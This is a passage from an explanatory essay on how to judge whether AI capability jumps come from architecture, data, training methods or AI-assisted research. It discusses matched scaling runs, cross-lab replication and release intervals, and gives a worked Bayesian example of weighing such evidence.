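| The old design gains as much from the new data | Better data | Distillation from a larger model |
| Other laboratories get the same gain with their own data and chips | A discovery that others can copy | A new training method |
| Newly trained generations arrive at ever shorter intervals | Research done by AI | An architecture that trains faster, or more chips |

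The matched runs are the most informative, but they need to cover at least three sizes because two points can't show whether an advantage grows steadily. Outsiders would have to wait for a published comparison like the one Merrill and colleagues made for Olmo Hybrid.

When other companies replicate a capability gain, that can rule out explanations that depend on one company's private data or unusually large cluster. Replication is less useful for telling whether the gain came from architecture or training. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek and Google had their own by January 2025, even though the main change was in training method rather than architecture.

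Release dates are a poor substitute for generation times. The gaps between successive Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 5 were 73, 70, 42 and 57 days. The models gained 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points respectively on Epoch's index, so the shortest gap came with one of the smaller gains. Companies can also release several models from one pretraining run, and they do not usually publish their generation times.

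AI's contribution to research is becoming harder to isolate. The obvious experiment is to have some teams work without AI, but Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, reports that METR can hardly run such studies any more because nobody wants to give up the tools.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh evidence of this kind. Suppose that, before seeing any details, an observer gives a 10% chance that a new architecture caused a particular jump. The company then publishes training runs in which the advantage widens with scale. The observer thinks this result had a 60% chance of appearing if architecture was the cause and a 20% chance if it was not, so it is three times likelier under the hypothesis. Out of 100 such jumps, 10 would come from architecture and 6 of those would show the result. So would 18 of the other 90. The updated probability is

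$$\frac{6}{6+18} = 25\%$$

A second piece of evidence, equally strong and fully independent, would raise the probability from 25% to 50%. Replication by another laboratory would probably add less, because a better training recipe could produce both the widening gain and the replication. If replication were only 1.5 times as likely under the hypothesis as without it, the probability would rise from 25% to 33%.

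On the same assumptions, matched runs that showed a constant advantage rather than a widening one would lower the observer's estimate from 10% to about 5%. The benchmark jump alone would leave the estimate at 10% if the jump were equally likely under every explanation.
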